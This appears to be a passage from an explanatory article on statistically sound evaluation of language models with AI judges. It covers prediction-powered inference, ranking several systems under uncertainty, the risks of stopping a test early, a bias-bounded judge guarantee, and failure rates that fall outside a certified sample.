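Perfect agreement in a small sample can also mislead. If the judge matches people on all 30 labels, PPI treats the judge as perfect, much as Feng and colleagues' formula does when a judge catches all five failures. The software has no safeguard against this yet. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items on which the judge errs slightly in opposite directions, and disclosing them.

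Arawjo advises against using judges whose squared correlation with the human labels is below 0.2, and recommends at least 0.4. The judge in the worked case is right at 0.2.

### Ranking several models

Ranking eight systems involves 28 pairwise comparisons, and the evaluator has to allow for an error in any of them. Arawjo illustrates this with eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support messages, scored against known correct answers rather than by an AI judge. With 20 test messages, the highest-scoring prompt was not actually the best one 43% of the time. Intervals that allowed for all 28 comparisons could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples, compared with 97% when there were 80 messages. When the test is small, a ranking that accounts for this uncertainty will therefore often report the systems as tied.

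Evaluators can save labels by using earlier results to pick the closest contests for people to judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* addresses this setting. Stopping as soon as a winner appears is as risky here as in a data audit. If an evaluator compares two equally good models at the 5% significance level after each of five equal batches of labels, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a false winner is about 14%.

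### A guarantee of stability without human labels

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a guarantee about how much a judge's scores would move if irrelevant features of the answers changed. The guarantee requires no human labels. The evaluator alters such a feature, for example by reformatting an answer without changing its content, and measures how far the scores typically move. The method then pulls all the scores toward a central value and adds a little random noise.

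The guarantee is that a random change of the same kind will move the adjusted scores by more than a tolerance *τ* with probability at most *δ*. It requires

*τ* > Δ√(2/*δ*),

where Δ is the typical movement, taken over the whole list of scores. With *τ* at 0.5 and *δ* at 1%, Δ must be below 0.035. If reformatting typically moved the original scores by 0.35, the method would have to shrink the differences between scores to about a tenth of their size. The shrinking does the work, because the theorem sets a maximum for the noise and no minimum above zero.

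Feuer and colleagues applied this to four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The adjusted results correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. But the original rankings came from the same judges, so a high correlation doesn't show that either version is right. Meeting the guarantee doesn't show this either, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would meet it perfectly.

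The guarantee also holds only for the fixed set of answers, and only for the kinds of change the evaluator tested or unknown biases that move the scores no more than those changes do. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. Their method can show that formatting has little influence on a score, but not that a model's failure rate is below 5%.

### Failures outside the certificate

A certified failure rate applies to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on 2% of such prompts and passes a 5% limit. If a tenth of its prompts later come in a language the test didn't include, and the model fails on 40% of those, its overall failure rate rises to 5.8%. Judging more outputs or collecting more human labels from the original test wouldn't reveal this. Fiedler warns that the judge's error rates can also differ between the labeled answers and later ones, and that the recommended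 checks would not detect the change.

Feng and colleagues caution that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate. The same is true of a data audit. Suppose reviewers recognize failures in 2% of a model's outputs, while another 4% contain coding errors that both the reviewers and the judge miss. The model can pass the 5% limit with a true failure rate of 6%, and ten times as many labels from the same reviewers would make it more likely to pass.
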